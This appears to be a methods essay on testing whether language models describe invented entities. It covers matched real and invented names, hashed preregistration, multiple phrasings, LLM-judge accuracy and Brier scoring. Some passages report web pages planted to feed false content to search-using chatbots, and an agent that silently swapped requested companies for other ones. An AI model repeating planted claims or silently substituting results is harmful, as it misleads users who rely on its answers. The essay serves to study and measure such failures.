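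The real names should resemble the invented ones as closely as possible. *Refusing the Impossible* paired some of its impossible requests with 91 possible ones that differed by a small edit, such as replacing a nonexistent package with a real one that does the same job. Models wrongly refused the possible requests only once in 1,547 times, so general caution does not explain their refusals of the impossible ones.

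Testers cannot always find good real matches for invented names. When Jung and Gonen collected rare and common names, they found no legal terms rare enough to use, and only 23 common elections to compare with 100 invented ones. Testers should therefore compare real and invented names within each category, since an overall difference could reflect the mix of categories.

Including common real names in the test shows whether a model declines too often. Rare real names should be included too, because a forecaster may be good only at predicting whether a model will describe anything obscure. The forecaster should give probabilities for the rare and invented names without knowing which are which.

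### Fixing the forecasts

Churilov committed a plan to the project's repository before checking any live registry, and published a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. Churilov also logged 20 later changes to the plan, 13 of them before the first live check and only one after the analysis. Because the repository was private, readers have to take the dates on trust.

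A forecaster could give an outside party the hash of a file containing the names and probabilities before the test, and release the file afterwards. This would prove that the forecasts were made before the test, while keeping the names private until then. The forecaster also needs to keep the raw answers. When Churilov went back to the stored data, the earlier method gave 139 names that all five models had invented, not the 127 originally reported.

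### Asking more than once

The wording of a request can matter as much as the name in it. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models fabricated 21 percentage points more often when requests were phrased as routine work than when they were phrased as questions. But each request appeared in only one of ten phrasings, so if a model accepted one package and rejected another, the difference could come from either the packages or the phrasing. Every name in a test should therefore appear in the same set of wordings, including some that ask whether the thing exists and some that assume it does.

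Kim and colleagues' tests suggest that about ten wordings should be enough. When they changed the sampling settings instead of the wording, Llama's answers matched word for word only 34% of the time but got the same label 85% of the time. Adding new wordings may therefore provide more information than repeating one wording many times.

Testers also have to define in advance what counts as asserting a name. If a model has a 10% chance of accepting a name in each independent answer, it has a 65% chance of accepting it at least once in ten answers (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The name would usually count as asserted under an "at least once" rule but almost never under a majority rule. It is better to forecast the share of answers in which the model accepts the name.

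Testers should record the exact model version with every answer. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through a general label that DeepSeek can reassign to a different model, and during the same period the service returned a newer model's identifier. Some of the answers may therefore have come from the newer model.

### Scoring the answers

The scoring needs a rule for answers that silently switch to a similar real thing. Jung and Gonen inspected such answers for 50 invented names whose altered versions occurred in their corpus. The altered version meant the same thing for 25 names and something different for 20, and five were unclear. If the meaning is the same, the invented name may be real under another spelling and should be removed from the test. If the meaning is different, the answer needs its own category, because the model has misled the user without describing the invented thing. The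 business agent made this kind of switch on 20 of the 21 requests where it searched, reporting other companies, sometimes more than a dozen.

Abstentions also need checking, because more than a third of those Jung and Gonen read made specific claims about related things, some of them false. An answer should therefore get one score for whether it accepts the supplied name and another for whether it invents anything else. Otherwise, a forecaster who correctly predicted that the model would reject the "Delta Air train crash" might be marked wrong because the model made up a derailment.

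Vague answers are harder to score. The instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) class a vague wrong answer as incorrect but not as a hallucination, unless it contradicts the reference answer or includes a specific false detail. If the right answer is "unknown", any confident specific claim counts as a hallucination. Under these rules, calling the invented "hemophilia lymphoma" a medical condition might not count as a hallucination, but giving its symptoms would. For invented names, it seems better to count both answers as acceptance and record separately how much detail the model added.

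Most large tests use another language model as the judge. *Refusing the Impossible* compared its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with human labels on 138 answers:

| Human label | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

The judge agreed with people on 130 of the 138, or 94%. That rate may still be too low when assertions are rare. If a judge caught all 20 assertions in the hypothetical test but wrongly labeled 5% of the other 180 answers as assertions, it would report 29 assertions, nine of them mislabeled. The judge in the table never mistook a refusal for a hallucination, so it might do better on invented names, where most good answers are refusals. Even so, people should check every answer the judge labels an assertion, plus a random sample of the rest.

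The same judge often classed an empty answer as a refusal when its input also included a note explaining that the request was impossible. The researchers added a fixed rule for these cases, which affected 33 of 6,137 responses. Jung and Gonen's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models they tested. Using a different judge would avoid any suspicion that a model scores its own answers too generously.

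### Scoring the forecasts

The hypothetical results can be set out like this:

| | Model asserted it | Model did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged names that the model asserted, 12 of 20 or 60%. Recall is the share of asserted names that the forecaster had flagged, also 12 of 20. The two are equal here only because the forecaster flagged as many names as the model asserted. Lift is precision divided by the overall rate, 60% / 10% = 6, so the model asserted a flagged name six times as often as an average one. Accuracy is less informative here because the forecaster was right about 184 of the 200 names (92%), only slightly more than the 180 (90%) that someone who flagged nothing would have gotten right.

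These measures ignore how sure the forecaster was. The Brier score takes that into account:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

where p is the probability given to a name, and o is 1 if the model asserted the name and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. For a constant forecast of 10%, each of the 20 asserted names adds 0.81 and each of the other 180 adds 0.01, so the score is (16.2 + 1.8) / 200 = 0.09.

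| Forecast | Flagged names | Other names | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, correct average | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Constant, average too high | 20% | 20% | 0.100 |
| Flags with moderate confidence | 60% | 5% | 0.062 |
| Flags with complete confidence | 100% | 0% | 0.080 |

The moderate and the completely confident forecasters flagged the same names, so their precision, recall and lift are identical, but their calibration differs. The moderate forecaster is well calibrated, because the model asserted 12 of the 20 names given a 60% chance and eight of the 180 given 5%. The completely confident one loses most of the advantage because it was certain and wrong 16 times. Calibration alone isn't enough either, since the constant 10% forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't single out any names.

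Twenty flagged names are too few to estimate a forecaster's long-run precision closely. With 12 successes in 20, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

### What a forecast has to beat

The simplest baseline predicts that the model will assert every new name with the same probability, its average rate on earlier names, since the rate on the new names isn't known in advance. Where rates differ by category or wording, the baseline should use the average for each. A forecaster who has only learned that models accept nonexistent JavaScript packages more often than Python ones would then do no better than the baseline.

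Two other baselines are name frequency, which for invented names has to mean the frequency of their parts, and closeness to a real name, the feature with the highest correlation in PhantomBench (0.21). If scores and acceptance both followed normal curves, a correlation of that size would put only three or four asserted names among the 20 flagged, compared with two for random flagging.

The toughest comparison is with a forecast that combines category, frequency and closeness. If that forecast scored 0.065 in the hypothetical test, a probe of the model's internal activity that scored 0.062 would have added little. With only 20 assertions, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

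### Keeping the names unpublished

An invented name stops being a good test item once people write about it. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

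The preprints contained many clues that the disease was invented. Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that one stated that the whole paper was made up, and that the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A peer-reviewed journal still published a paper that cited the work and named bixonimania as an emerging condition. Labeling a published test item as fictional is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

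Web search can spread a name even faster. On a personal website, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain ranked tech reporters by their results at the nonexistent "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship". Futurism reports that Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claims within 24 hours, but Claude did not. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the website gets little traffic.

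Those are single cases, but Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested the problem systematically in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They published one page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage, some of them newly coined terms, and questioned three chatbots that search the web. Material from the pages appeared in 31% of the responses. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the material they cited or used.

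Training can have a longer-lasting effect. Snoswell and colleagues gave models extracts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Publishing a test could have the opposite effect, because a model could learn from it that the names are fake and reject them without getting better at judging new ones.

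Testers should keep the names private, generate new ones for each test and search for them again just before querying the model. Churilov's list of shared inventions was accidentally public for about six months, and at least one copy is still online. People registered the published names no more often than the unpublished ones, but that doesn't show whether later models will have trained on the published names.

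### A perfect score on a small, old test

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, made an early attempt to measure hallucination by giving GPT-3.5 the over-claiming questionnaire that Paulhus and colleagues had developed for people. The model made no errors in either of two sessions. Speed concluded that the questionnaire would not detect hallucinations in language models and stopped using it.

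The perfect score has several possible explanations. The standard questionnaire has only 30 invented items, so a model that accepted 9% of such items would still have about a 6% chance of accepting none. Repeating the same items adds little evidence. The questionnaire also asks directly how familiar each item is, and later models did much better on direct questions than on questions that presupposed the thing existed.

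The questionnaire dates from 2003 at the latest, so GPT-3.5 may also have seen it in training. Speed did not consider this a major concern, because many of the study's tests were hard to find and the model's answers varied between sessions. But its score on this questionnaire did not vary. The model might simply have been good at the task, and newly invented items would have helped to distinguish skill from memory of the old ones.

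### New domains and later models

A forecast that works on one set of prompts may not work on another. The package study used questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and questions written by a language model. Across the five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions were invented in answers to the Stack Overflow questions, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% in answers to the model-written ones. A forecast based on the average Stack Overflow rate would have been far too low for the model-written questions.

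Rankings can also change with newer models. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found more invented packages in JavaScript than in Python. Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and found the reverse for all of them, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

Testers should keep the forecasting method fixed while they try it on new names from the same domain, then on a new domain, and then on a later model, and they should report each result separately. They could also allow one adjustment, using a small sample of the new model's answers to reset the average predicted rate without changing the ranking of names. If this returns the Brier score to its earlier level, the main change is in how often the new model gives confident answers about nonexistent entities. If it does not, the method no longer predicts which names are most likely to get such answers.
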